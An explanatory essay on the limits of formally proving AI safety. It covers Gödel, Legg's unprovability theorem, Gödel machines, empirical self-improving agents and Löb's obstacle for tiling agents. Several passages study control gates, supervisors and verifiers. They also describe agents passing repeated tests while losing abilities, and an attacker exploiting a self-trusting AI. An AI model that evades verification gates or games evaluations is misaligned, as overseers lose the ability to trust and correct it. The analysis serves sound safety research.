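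Two further mistakes concern first-order logic, in which variables stand for the objects under discussion, such as numbers. In second-order logic, they can also stand for properties or sets of those objects. One mistake is the forum question's claim that Gödel's theorem applies only to first-order logic. The theorem covers any system that meets the three conditions, and Gödel's 1931 paper dealt with a version of the system in *Principia Mathematica*, which goes beyond first-order logic.

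Gumbau Mezquita makes a different error when he argues that first-order logic is "too weak" and "does not contain PA". PA is a first-order theory. First-order logic cannot express "every property" in a single induction axiom, so PA has infinitely many, one for each formula.

He may mean that PA does not describe the whole numbers uniquely, which is a real limitation. Its axioms are also true of other structures, called non-standard models, which contain all the ordinary numbers followed by extra ones. Second-order axioms can exclude these structures, but second-order logic has no complete set of rules for proofs that a machine can check. This limitation does not make a safety proof in PA unreliable, because whatever PA proves is true in every structure that fits its axioms, including the ordinary numbers.

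His argument also confuses two meanings of "complete". First-order logic is complete because it can prove every statement that is true in all the structures that fit the axioms. A theory is complete if it proves or disproves every statement in its language. PA is an incomplete theory that uses a complete logic, so Gödel's earlier completeness theorem does not conflict with his incompleteness theorems. The mistake doesn't affect Gumbau Mezquita's statement of the incompleteness theorem, but he is wrong that designers must choose between a logic too weak for arithmetic and one without complete proof rules.

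The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see that G is true where a machine cannot prove it, so human minds must be more than machines. If they were right, people might be able to see that programs like Searcher are safe even when no formal checker could prove it. But knowing that G is true requires knowing that F is consistent, and even experts get that wrong. In 1932 Alonzo Church, one of the founders of the theory of computation, suggested to Gödel that the theorem would not apply to Church's own new system. Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved that system inconsistent.

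### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) make a more careful argument that also compares people with machines. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, they prove that an AI cannot be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, under their own definitions of all three. The version presented at FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing, is titled *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* and replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning".

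In both papers, a system receives a problem and either answers it or abstains. It is accurate if it never gives a false answer. A group of people trust it if they assume it is accurate, whether because of a proof, a series of tests or a mistake. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

To see why the three conflict, let A be a system that judges whether programs always stop, and suppose for now that A itself always finishes. Consider a program with these instructions:

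1. Run A on this program's own text.
2. If A answers that the program always stops, loop for ever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If A answers that the program always stops, the program loops and the answer is false. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so the program stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove this by the same reasoning. A cannot give the correct answer without making it false, so A lacks human-level reasoning.

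The full proof does not assume that A finishes. Its program takes two inputs, another program *P* and a written record of A's work on *P*. Checking a record takes finite time, even if running A might not. If the record is genuine and ends with A approving *P*, the program runs *P* on the same two inputs and returns something different from *P*'s output. Otherwise it stops at once. If A is accurate, any *P* it approves will stop, so this program always stops too. But if A could approve this program, someone could give the program its own text and the record of that approval. It would then have to return something different from its own output, which is impossible. The result also covers systems that make random choices, since A has no chance of approving the program.

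Slightly relaxing the demand for accuracy does not help. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that always finishes, where any probability it states must be right to within 0.25. They construct a program that stops with at least 99 per cent probability, but the system must always abstain on it.

The proof is correct, but humans have an advantage in it only because they assume that A is accurate. Similarly, someone who adds "F is consistent" to F can prove Searcher safe. If the assumption about A is false, their proof does not establish the conclusion. Another AI could make the same assumption about A and solve the problem just as easily, but it would fail on a program written about itself.

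People face the same problem. Suppose Anna never gives a false answer, and someone asks her, "Will Anna answer no to this question?" Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so she must stay silent. Any friend who trusts her can correctly say that she will not answer no. By a similar definition, Anna would fall short of human-level reasoning. The standard is very demanding because it compares one reasoner with everybody else, including on problems designed to make that reasoner fail.

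Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result is about the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add, more speculatively, that programs that query an AI about themselves may become plausible as AI grows more general. An AI that must abstain on such a program can still tell the user that it has no answer.

Never making a false claim is very different from being friendly. A system could meet this definition of safety by answering "don't know" to everything, or by answering every question correctly while poisoning a reservoir. A friendly AI might fail to meet it by being wrong about tomorrow's weather. The 2025 paper noted that its definition leaves out many aspects of safety, and "accuracy" is a much better name for what the theorem covers.

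The 2026 version also has a theorem about whether programs enter "harmful" states. It shows that an accurate and trusted A must fail to recognise some harmless program as harmless, even though people who trust A can prove that the program is harmless. This matters if people want to use A to approve other software. But the theorem assumes that A always finishes and never enters a harmful state, so it does not rule out a proof that A is harmless.

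## Shane Legg's theorem on powerful predictors and its extension to friendliness

Searcher and Pérez-Acle's program are contrived to defeat a proof checker. Shane Legg found an unprovable property that seems much closer to what people want from an AI. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), he proved that above some level of predictive ability, a fixed formal system cannot prove that any particular program has reached that level. The theorem covers every program that good at prediction, including any built for a useful purpose. It is a precise version of premise 3, but for power rather than friendliness.

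### Learning to predict a sequence

Legg started from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff's method considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It quickly learns to predict any sequence that a program can generate, but no computer can carry it out. Legg wanted to know whether a computable method could be as simple and general.

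In Legg's set-up, a program generates an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor is another program, which takes the symbols so far and always finishes with a guess, 0 or 1, at the next one. There is no limit on the time or memory it can use. A predictor *p* learns a sequence *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃… if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. Formally, there must be a number *r* such that *p*(*x*₁…*x*ₙ) = *x*ₙ₊₁ for every *n* ≥ *r*. This *r* can be arbitrarily large, and nobody has to know what it is.

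By this definition, a very simple predictor can learn a very complex sequence. Suppose a sequence starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever. A predictor that always predicts 0 will make about half a million mistakes on the random bits and none after that. For any one sequence that a program can generate, there is a predictor that learns it, because the predictor can contain that program and copy its output.

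But no predictor learns all of these sequences. Given any predictor, we can write a program that repeatedly runs it on the sequence so far and prints the opposite of the symbol it predicts next. The predictor is wrong about every symbol of the resulting sequence, which we will call its spoiler. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 at the start and afterwards guesses that the last symbol will repeat, its spoiler is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a pattern that is easy to continue.

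Letting the predictor make random choices hardly helps. The program that generates the spoiler can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess each symbol, then print the less likely one, so the predictor will do no better than a coin toss.

### Why powerful predictors are complex

Since no predictor can learn everything, Legg considered predictors that learn every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity *n* or less. P*ₙ* is the set of these predictors, and a larger *n* means a more powerful predictor.

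Legg's Theorem 4.3 states that every predictor in P*ₙ* has a complexity of about *n* or more. Suppose the instructions for running a predictor and printing the opposite of its guesses take up 50 bits. A predictor with a complexity of 900 bits would then have a spoiler with a complexity of at most 950. Every predictor in P₁₀₀₀ learns all sequences that simple, but this predictor gets its own spoiler wrong at every step, so it is not in P₁₀₀₀. The same reasoning excludes any predictor with a complexity below 950 bits. The 50 bits are invented, but the real figure also stays the same however large *n* becomes.

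This gives premise 2 some support that the sceptics' argument lacked. At least for this kind of power, a powerful system has to be complex in a sense we can define without mentioning proofs.

The difficulty remains even when the predictor has to learn only one sequence. For every *n*, Legg constructed a sequence, with a complexity of little more than *n*, that no predictor shorter than *n* bits can learn. The construction resembles fixing each horse race so that the tipster with the best record so far is wrong, where the tipsters are all the predictors shorter than *n* bits. Suppose one tipster made only finitely many mistakes. After his last mistake, some other tipster would have to lead before every race, and would be wrong each time. Because the number of tipsters is finite, the others would all eventually have worse records than his, so he would lead and be wrong again. Every tipster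 must therefore be wrong infinitely often.

Predictors in P*ₙ* do exist, and some are only slightly longer than *n* bits. Let *h* be the number of programs of *n* bits or less that go on printing symbols for ever, and write this number into the predictor. When the predictor has seen *k* symbols, it does the following:

1. Run all the programs of *n* bits or less side by side until *h* of them have printed *k* + 1 symbols.
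2. Discard those whose first *k* symbols do not match the sequence so far.
3. Take the first remaining program in a fixed order and answer with its next symbol, or with 0 if none remains.

When *k* is small, some of the *h* programs that reach *k* + 1 symbols may later stop printing. But a program that stops printing produces only finitely many symbols, so once *k* is large enough, only the *h* programs that print forever can reach *k* + 1. These programs generate finitely many different sequences, so a long enough opening stretch is enough to distinguish them, and from then on the predictor is always right. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of *n* bits or less, so storing *h* takes about *n* bits.

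The recipe is short, and anyone can follow every step except finding *h*. Watching the programs run doesn't reveal *h*, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion years might still print another symbol.

### Power that F cannot prove

By Theorem 7.1, for any suitable formal system F, there is a number *m* such that for every *n* above *m*, F cannot prove that any particular predictor in P*ₙ* belongs to P*ₙ*. Legg estimated that *m* would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of F and programming language. A thousand bits is about 125 letters of plain text, so the limit is low enough to be a concern.

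The proof uses the same kind of search as Chaitin's theorem. A program goes through the proofs in F until it finds one whose last line has the form "*p* belongs to P₁₀₀₀", for some particular *p*, and then prints that *p*. Suppose the search program is 900 bits long, including 10 bits for the number 1,000. If it finds such a proof, the complexity of *p* is at most 900, because a 900-bit program printed it. But everything in P₁₀₀₀ has a complexity of at least 950. So *p* is not in P₁₀₀₀, and F has proved something false. A sound F therefore contains no such proof.

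Larger values of *n* make the conflict worse. When *n* is one million, the search program needs only 10 more bits to write *n*, while the complexity of everything in P*ₙ* rises to at least 999,950.

Legg stated the theorem for any consistent system that can express these statements, but his proof assumes that whatever the search finds is true, so it needs F to be sound. Consistency alone is too weak. For example, a system with no inference rules, whose axioms are all the statements of the form "*p* belongs to P*ₙ*", is consistent, yet it proves every true statement of that form along with all the false ones. Consistency is enough if F also contains enough arithmetic, as PA does, because we can then carry out the argument about the search program within F. If F proved that *p* belongs to P₁₀₀₀, it could also prove that *p* does not, so if F is consistent, it proves no statement of this kind.

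The argument works because great predictive power implies high complexity. If F includes enough arithmetic, it can prove Theorem 4.3, so a proof that *p* belongs to P*ₙ* would yield a proof that *p* has a complexity of about *n* or more, which Chaitin's theorem rules out. F can still prove some properties of complex programs, as the program with a billion random bits showed. But it can't prove that a program has a property if it can also prove that only complex programs have that property.

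### The missing fact

Legg concluded that mathematicians could never discover any of these very powerful predictors. This goes further than his theorem, which covers only one fixed formal system. For each *n*, one extra fact is enough to make one of these predictors provable.

The fact is the value of *h*. If we add to F an axiom stating that exactly *h* programs of *n* bits or less print forever, with the correct number in place of *h*, the explanation of why the predictor stops making mistakes becomes a proof in the new system that the predictor belongs to P*ₙ*. This doesn't contradict Legg's theorem, because the axiom contains a number about *n* bits long, so a program that searches the new system's proofs has to be about *n* bits longer, which raises *m* above *n*.

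Nobody knows which value of *h* to write. For *n* = 1,000 there are 2¹⁰⁰¹ possible values, a number with 302 digits. F cannot prove which value is right, because it could then prove that the predictor belongs to P₁₀₀₀. Anyone who relies on F already has reasons to believe the axiom "F is consistent", but nobody has a reason to believe one value of *h* over its neighbours. A wrong value could leave the predictor waiting forever for a program that will never print.

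The theorem does describe a real limit, but an unusual one. F can prove that one of the 2¹⁰⁰¹ versions of the predictor belongs to P₁₀₀₀, but not which one. For each possible number, F can also prove the statement "if exactly this many programs print for ever, then the predictor containing this number belongs to P₁₀₀₀". This statement has a short proof even for the correct number, although F can then prove neither its premise nor its conclusion.

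### Sequences that our universe could generate

Legg extended his results to reinforcement learners, programs that must predict which actions will earn rewards and learn to do so by trial and error. He concluded that extremely powerful ones must also be complex, and that people cannot discover them mathematically. Whether this matters for real AI depends on which kinds of sequences require P*ₙ*.

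They are sequences that take an enormous amount of time to compute. Legg's Lemma 6.2 describes one small, fixed predictor that learns every sequence for which, from some point onwards, some program can compute the *n*th symbol within 2ⁿ steps. After seeing *n* symbols, the predictor runs every program of *n* bits or fewer for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It keeps the programs whose output matches the sequence so far, and its prediction is the next symbol from the first of these in a fixed order. Once the right program is among those it keeps, each program earlier in the order can cause at most one more mistake, because a wrong prediction rules that program out permanently. Any computable function could replace 2ⁿ as the limit, however fast it grows.

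Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, used this lemma to answer Legg. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, he cited an estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history. When *n* is 400, 2ⁿ is already larger than that. If the estimate is roughly right, nothing in our universe could take so long to generate a sequence that the small predictor couldn't learn it. Hibbard thought it reasonable to call it an elegant universal predictor for the physical world, which is what Legg had been looking for.

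Nobody could ever use this predictor, because after 400 symbols a single guess would require running about 2⁴⁰¹ programs for 2⁴⁰¹ steps each, or some 10²⁴¹ steps altogether. Hibbard accepted this and left open whether a predictor efficient enough to run in our universe could learn everything that the universe can generate. But F can easily prove that the slow predictor learns all those sequences, so Legg's theorem does not rule out proofs of very great predictive power.

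Probably nobody would want a predictor in P*ₙ* for large *n* either, because all of them are hopelessly slow. We can show this by adapting the racecourse argument. We list all programs in an endless row and allow each one 2ᵏ steps to guess after *k* symbols, counting a late answer as 0. A program's score is its place in the row plus its number of mistakes, and we choose each new symbol to contradict the guess of the program with the lowest score. If a predictor kept to the time limit and made only finitely many mistakes, its score would eventually stop rising. Only finitely many programs could ever score lower, and each adds a mistake whenever it has the lowest score, so the predictor would eventually have the lowest score itself and be wrong again, a contradiction.

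A program of some fixed length can generate this sequence. Once *n* is larger than that length, every predictor in P*ₙ* has to learn the sequence, and so must keep exceeding the time limit. After 400 symbols, exceeding it takes more steps than could have been run in the age of the universe. Legg's theorem is correct that F can't prove that a practical AI belongs to P*ₙ* for large *n*, but no practical AI belongs to that set.

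Hibbard noted that spoilers have counterparts in financial markets, warfare and politics, where opponents watch each other's predictions and try to upset them. He modelled this as a game between a predictor and an "evader", and proved that if either side has enough computing power to simulate every possible opponent, it can always win. He also ran experiments with much simpler players, which stored their opponent's habits in tables that grew when they won and shrank when they lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the memory and kept it, although adding enough random moves made the game stable.

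An AI's success against rivals depends partly on how much computing power the rivals have, so a proof about the AI's program alone cannot establish that it will win. This limit does not depend on Gödel's or Chaitin's theorems.

### Legg's attempt at a theorem about friendliness

Legg published a blog post, "Unprovability of Friendly AI", on 15 September 2006, about a month before his paper on prediction came out as a technical report. Hibbard summarised the debate that followed between Legg and Yudkowsky. Legg's proof was meant to show that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that the AI would keep its friendly intentions as it changed.

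Ten years later, Nintil's *on the possible futility of friendly ai research*, a blog post by a writer sympathetic to Legg's conclusion, reported that the proof sketch "wasn't solid" and that it was independent of the theorem about prediction, which Legg had included in his doctoral thesis. The theorem is therefore unaffected by the sketch's failure and can't be used to repair the sketch.

Hibbard was not satisfied with Yudkowsky's reply. He argued that an AI's intentions exist only as states of a physical machine, so nobody can prove that they will last without proving that the AI can keep certain things true in the physical world.

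He is right that a proof about a program does not by itself guarantee anything about a machine. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* quotes a passage making a similar point, that a hardware fault or a short circuit could introduce an error after the design is complete. But Yudkowsky wanted only a proof of internal friendliness, which assumes that the hardware carries out the program correctly. Engineers can support that assumption with physics and testing.

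Hibbard's objection is stronger over a long period. Hardware wears out, and an AI that "evolves into the indefinite future" will have to replace its own. Whether the new machines work may then depend on how well the AI can engineer them and defend itself, which are the sort of achievements Legg said nobody could prove in advance. The assumption about hardware, modest for the computer an AI starts on, is much less so when it has to cover every computer the AI will ever build.

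Others have kept the conclusion without claiming a proof. Yampolskiy also quotes a writer who thought that proving an AI friendly would be hard, that proving such a proof impossible would also be hard, and that the question was still open. But the writer expected non-trivial properties of extremely complex systems to be unprovable. This is premise 3 with "probably" added. It may be reasonable as a guess about what people will manage to do, but Legg's theorem does little to support it, for the reason seen in the theorem's proof.

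Nintil used the theorem as an analogy, suggesting that perhaps people can prove friendliness for simple agents but not for complex ones, just as F can prove predictive power only up to a limit. The writer expected the first superintelligence to come from someone tinkering with advanced machine learning code, not from a design with a proof, though he later added a note saying he had become more optimistic about Friendly AI. The prediction about tinkering has held up well so far. The analogy is weaker, because F fails on powerful predictors only where power implies high complexity. To get a similar result for friendliness, someone would have to show that friendliness implies high complexity and that F can prove this implication.

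A sceptic might try to do this by arguing that human values are complicated, so any friendly AI would have to contain a long description of them and no simple program could be friendly. This resembles Theorem 4.3 but doesn't have the same consequence. Suppose the description is a million bits long and a friendly AI must contain it exactly. F can prove that an AI meets this requirement by comparing the two texts bit by bit. The AI may well have a complexity of nearly a million bits, but F cannot prove that it does, so there is no conflict with Chaitin's theorem. Legg's argument worked because the short definition of P*ₙ* allowed F to prove that every member is complex. Nobody has found a definition of friendliness with that feature.

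### Proving "powerful and friendly" or "friendly if powerful"

A commenter on the Nintil post, jsevillamol, suspected a simpler gap. From the outline, the argument seemed to jsevillamol to be that nobody can prove that an AI is both powerful and safe, because such a proof would also prove that it is powerful. This step is valid, since a formal system that proves "A and B" can also prove A. If F cannot prove that an AI is powerful, it can't prove that the AI is powerful and friendly. But this would be true even if friendliness were easy to prove.

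Suppose an engineer connects a predictor from P₂₀₀₀ to two lamps. A guess of 0 lights the left lamp, and a guess of 1 lights the right one. The program has no other outputs. If F's limit is around 1,000, F cannot prove that the predictor belongs to P₂₀₀₀. But F can prove in a few lines that the program never opens valve 7, because it can only light lamps. F therefore cannot prove "it belongs to P₂₀₀₀ and never opens valve 7", but only because it cannot prove the first half.

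The commenter suggested proving statements of the form "if this AI is powerful, then it is safe". F may be able to prove such a statement even when it cannot prove outright that the AI is safe. For example, suppose a computer controls a dam and lowers the reservoir whenever it predicts heavy rain. F might be unable to prove that the computer's predictions are good, and therefore that the valley will stay dry. But given the size of the gates and the greatest possible rainfall, F could still prove that if the predictions are right from some day onwards, the gates will always open in time after that day. The operators would then need other evidence about the predictions, such as how the computer performs on forty years of weather records.

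That evidence would not be proof, and the safety of the people in the valley would still depend on how reliable the predictions are. A conditional guarantee of this kind is most useful when an AI that fails the condition is harmless, as with a chess program that only loses games. It is less useful for a dam controller, which can drown people if it fails.

The condition must also be one that dangerous AIs would meet. The theorem "If this AI belongs to P₂₀₀₀, then it is friendly" would be useless if, as seems likely, 2,000 is large enough that every predictor in the set is impossibly slow. No AI that people could build would then meet the condition, and because logicians count a conditional as true whenever its condition is false, the theorem would be true even of a program designed to poison a reservoir. A real machine might meet the condition in "If this AI can outplan every human security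 team, then it is friendly", but that condition is much harder to state exactly.

As an example of proofs that assume power, the commenter jsevillamol cited work by researchers at MIRI, as Yudkowsky's institute was later called. They studied agents that can read each other's programs before playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. According to jsevillamol, they proved that a certain agent, powerful enough to solve the halting problem, will cooperate with an equivalent copy of itself. No real machine could be that powerful, but the researchers made the power part of the agent's definition, so they only had to prove what the agent would do with it. A later paper extended the work to agents that a computer could run.

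Nintil replied that a big gap remained between simple agents in simple games and a full AGI. This is fair, and the gap is as much in definition as in size, because "cooperates with its copy" is an exact condition and nobody has written one down for friendliness.

Power is also harder to separate from friendliness under some definitions of friendliness than others. An AI needs no ability to satisfy "never opens valve 7", but it needs some to benefit people. To cure a disease, for example, it must be able to predict what its drugs will do. If friendliness includes that much competence, proving an AI friendly means proving it powerful to some degree. But curing a disease doesn't require learning sequences that would take longer than the age of the universe to compute, and Legg's theorem sets no limit on proofs of more ordinary ability. Nobody yet knows how to give such a proof for a large neural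 network, so people will judge its competence by its results, as they judge a surgeon's.

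## Whether a guarantee survives self-modification

The simplest argument that a safety proof can survive any number of rewrites is by induction. Suppose a program runs a chemical plant, and its designers want valve 7 to stay shut. Every change to the program must go through a gate, a small component that installs a new version only if it comes with a machine-checkable proof that the version will never open valve 7 while it runs, and that it contains the same gate and can't be changed in any other way. The designers prove both properties for version 0. If a version has both properties, its replacement must have passed through the gate with a proof, so the replacement has them too. Therefore every later version has them.

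The argument depends on the proofs being right and the hardware working, but not on how intelligent the later versions become or whether anyone can follow what they do. The gate must also finish checking a new version before that version starts to run. Gumbau Mezquita points out that if a system keeps working while its verifier is checking a new version, an unchecked version will be in control for a time. Waiting for the check to finish avoids this but slows the system down.

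### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after finding a proof that the change would help. It starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and another program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which measures how well the machine is doing. The machine switches to a replacement program when the searcher finds a proof that switching now would bring more expected utility than keeping the current code. The replacement can change any of the software, including the proof searcher.

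If the machine keeps its current code, it also keeps searching, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for whatever the search might find later. Schmidhuber concluded that the machine would never accept a small improvement that prevented a larger one. Some of these proofs could be short. For example, if the initial program begins with a very long set-up phase in a world where pressing a lever always earns a reward, it may be easy to prove that the machine should stop setting up and start pressing.

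Schmidhuber's conclusion about the Gödel machine requires that whatever its axioms prove about utility is true. He assumed only that the axioms are consistent, and a consistent system can prove falsehoods. The guarantee is also about utility rather than friendliness, so a Gödel machine with a harmful utility function would become provably better at doing harm.

He accepted that the machine would miss any improvement whose benefit it could not prove, and he thought people could do little about them either. But people often adopt a change because they have tried it and it worked, without any proof that it helps.

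### Tests in place of proofs

The self-improving systems of 2025 and 2026 work by trial and error. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts that researchers could not build a workable version of the Gödel machine until powerful language-model agents arrived, and that they then relaxed the demand for proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent in one set-up and confuse it in another.

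The system starts with a single agent, a program that uses an existing language model to write software. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, has the agent rewrite its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It doesn't have to score higher than its parent, because a mediocre agent may lead to a much better one later. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on one set and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on another.

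The language model and the procedure for choosing which agents to develop stayed the same. Other systems leave more of the process open to change. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents modify the procedure that proposes modifications. Live-SWE-Agent, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), alters its own tools while working on a task.

Without proofs, the induction argument no longer applies, because a test score shows only how one version did on the tasks in the test. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber, reports a mismatch between agents' scores and their potential for further self-improvement, so the agent with the best score may not be the one that will improve most. The top scorer among hundreds of agents also probably owes part of its score to luck. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) sets out what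 else people need to establish before treating a successor's score as evidence that it will do better in use.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can even pass repeated tests while steadily losing abilities. Suppose an agent can do ten tasks correctly, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast at one more task but unable to do another. The score rises by one each time, so every update passes. After five updates the agent scores 5, but it can now do only five tasks. This happens without any cheating, and only a test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

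A gate that accepts only improvements proved in a sound system has the opposite weakness, because it will miss infinitely many others. Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. Their proof uses an update that, like the program Contrary, does the opposite of what the gate's test predicts.

### A theorem about rewriting

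Gumbau Mezquita argues that self-modification defeats certification altogether. He models a self-modifying AI as a program together with a rewrite rule, an algorithm that takes the text of any program and produces the text of the next version. His theorem concerns what happens to a property P when the rule is applied once, and it has three conditions:

1. If two programs compute the same thing, their rewritten versions also compute the same thing as each other.
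2. A program that never answers any input lacks P, and its rewritten version lacks P too.
3. At least one program has P but loses it when the rule rewrites it.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the rule leaves its status unchanged. A program's status is unchanged if it has P both before and after the rewrite, or lacks P both times.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of having an unchanged status. This property depends only on what a program computes (condition 1). The program that never answers has the property (condition 2), and some other program lacks it (condition 3). The property is therefore non-trivial in Rice's sense, so no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

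The theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita draws a much stronger corollary from it. He concludes that even when people know a program has P, no algorithm can determine whether the next version will have it. He also concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. Since he regards open-ended change as essential to general intelligence, this would limit certification to narrow AI.

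### A system that never stops changing

A small example shows that the corollary does not follow. Let P be the property of answering every input, and let the rewritten program respond to any input as follows:

1. Run the old program on input 0.
2. If the answer is even, run the old program on the current input and add 2 to its answer.
3. If the answer to input 0 is odd, loop for ever.

This rule meets all three conditions. What the new program computes depends only on what the old one computes. If the old program never answers, the new one never gets past step 1, so it never answers either. A program that answers 1 to everything has P, but its rewritten version loops forever.

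Now suppose a system starts as a program that answers 0 to every input, and each new version's answer is 2 higher than the last. The system never stops changing, because each version computes something that no earlier version did. But we can prove by induction that every version answers every input. Version 0 always answers 0, and if version *n* always answers 2*n*, then version *n* + 1 always answers 2*n* + 2. This proof is easy to formalize in PA, and it covers every future version.

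The claim about the next version fails here too. If we know that a program answers every input, we can run it on input 0. If the answer is even, the next version will answer every input, and so will all the versions after that. The theorem rules out only a test that works for every program, including those that might never answer. This method has to work only for programs already known to have P, so the corollary's proof is wrong to assume that such a method would contradict the theorem.

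Gumbau Mezquita's own example of a rewrite rule shows the same thing. The rule keeps a program's answer to input 0 and removes all its other answers. A program that answers every input will always stop doing so after the rewrite, so anyone who predicts this will be right.

His claim about the next version does hold for some other properties. Suppose P is "never opens valve 7", which is true of a program that does nothing, and suppose the rule for modification is that the new version runs the old program on input 0 and then opens the valve. If the old program never opens the valve, the new version is safe only if the old program never halts on input 0, and no algorithm can tell in general whether such a program halts. But no designer has to adopt this rule, and a gate that demands proofs would block it.

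Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if designers permit only a small, fixed set of changes, though he thinks the system would then be less able to improve. Some properties can be guaranteed under a very mild restriction. Suppose a fixed outer program passes each question to an AI and replies "don't know" if the AI hasn't answered within an hour. The AI can rewrite itself in any way, and the whole system will always answer as long as the AI cannot alter the outer program.

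He also argues that certifying each version in turn never guarantees lasting safety. In the chemical plant it does, because each certificate covers the gate as well as the valve. He doesn't think a second AI could supervise the first either, because a supervisor able to judge a general AI would have to be a general AI itself and would need its own supervisor. This may be true of a supervisor that has to work out for itself what the AI will do. But a proof checker only has to check a proof, which the AI can supply, and the same small checker can be used for every version.

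### Löb's theorem

An AI faces a more serious difficulty when it has to judge its successor's reasoning. The gate at the chemical plant only checks that a new version leaves valve 7 alone and still contains the gate. No simple component can recognise friendliness, so an AI that cares about being friendly would need another reason to believe its successor will make good decisions. If the successor bases its decisions on proofs, the AI has to trust those proofs. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem limits how far a formal system can justify trust in its own proofs.

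Write Prov(S) for "F proves S". Anyone who trusts F believes that if F proves S, then S is true. It would be natural to expect F to prove this too, for every statement S. But Löb's theorem says that for any F with enough arithmetic, such as PA or ZFC,

if F proves "Prov(S) → S", then F proves S.

F can therefore prove "if F proves S, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which S is "0 = 1".

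The general case also follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose F proves "Prov(S) → S", and let F* be F with the added axiom that S is false. F* can then prove that F does not prove S. F* is inconsistent only if F proves S, so F* has in effect proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so F* is inconsistent, and F proves S.

*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) describes a danger for an AI that trusts its own verification. Such an AI will accept any claim that it can show would be true if it accepted it. An attacker could therefore look for a harmful claim that comes true when the AI endorses it. For example, if a widely trusted AI predicted that a bank would fail, the prediction might cause the failure.

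### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what Löb's theorem means for self-modification. Yudkowsky presented a draft of their paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. The paper is about tiling agents, which approve building successors very similar to themselves, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an AI called Parent wants to build a successor called Child, and both take an action only if F proves that the action is safe. Parent wants Child to deal with situations that Parent has not considered, so it doesn't know which actions Child will take. To approve Child, it needs a proof in F that any action *a* that Child takes will be safe. Parent can see from Child's code that Child will take *a* only if F proves that *a* is safe. So Parent needs F to prove, for every action *a*,

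Prov(*a* is safe) → *a* is safe.

Suppose Parent, an AI that reasons in a formal system F, wants to build Child, a successor that takes an action only if F proves it safe. To trust Child's proofs, Parent would need to prove in F that any action F proves safe is in fact safe. By Löb's theorem, F can prove this only for actions that it already proves safe. Unless Parent has some other reason to think Child's actions will be safe, it must find a proof for every action Child might take, which means doing all of Child's reasoning in advance. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this failure of trust the Löbian obstacle.

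An AI stopped by the obstacle is still safe, and so is the gate. But the gate will reject every successor that reasons the same way as the AI, however good that successor is. The induction argument remains valid, though it may apply to few rewrites.

As with Searcher, human designers can get the missing proof by adding an axiom to F. Here, the axiom is that whatever F proves about safety is true. If they also give Parent this stronger system, Parent can approve a Child that uses F.

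The same idea works for a longer series. Let F₀ be F, and let each later system be the previous one plus an axiom that whatever the previous one proves about safety is true. An AI that uses F₁₀ can build a successor that uses F₉, which can build one that uses F₈, and so on down to F₀, for a total of ten rewrites. The last AI cannot approve a successor that acts on proofs in F₀, and the series has no weaker system for that successor to use.

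This is less restrictive than it sounds if people know roughly how many rewrites they need. To allow a billion rewrites, they can start at level one billion, which takes only a few more symbols to write down than level ten. If F₀ is PA, ZFC proves that all of these systems are sound. The later versions would also lose little ability to prove ordinary engineering facts, since PA alone can prove most of them.

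But an AI that keeps improving indefinitely would eventually run out of levels. If it started with an even stronger system that trusted all the numbered systems, it could wait until its first rewrite to choose the number of levels, but it would have to choose one then.

### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed in a 2013 paper that the series of agents does not have to end. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes their two ways of constructing an infinite sequence of agents in which each can prove that it is justified in activating the next. No agent's power of proof falls below a level fixed at the start. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said that they had only partly resolved the underlying puzzles.

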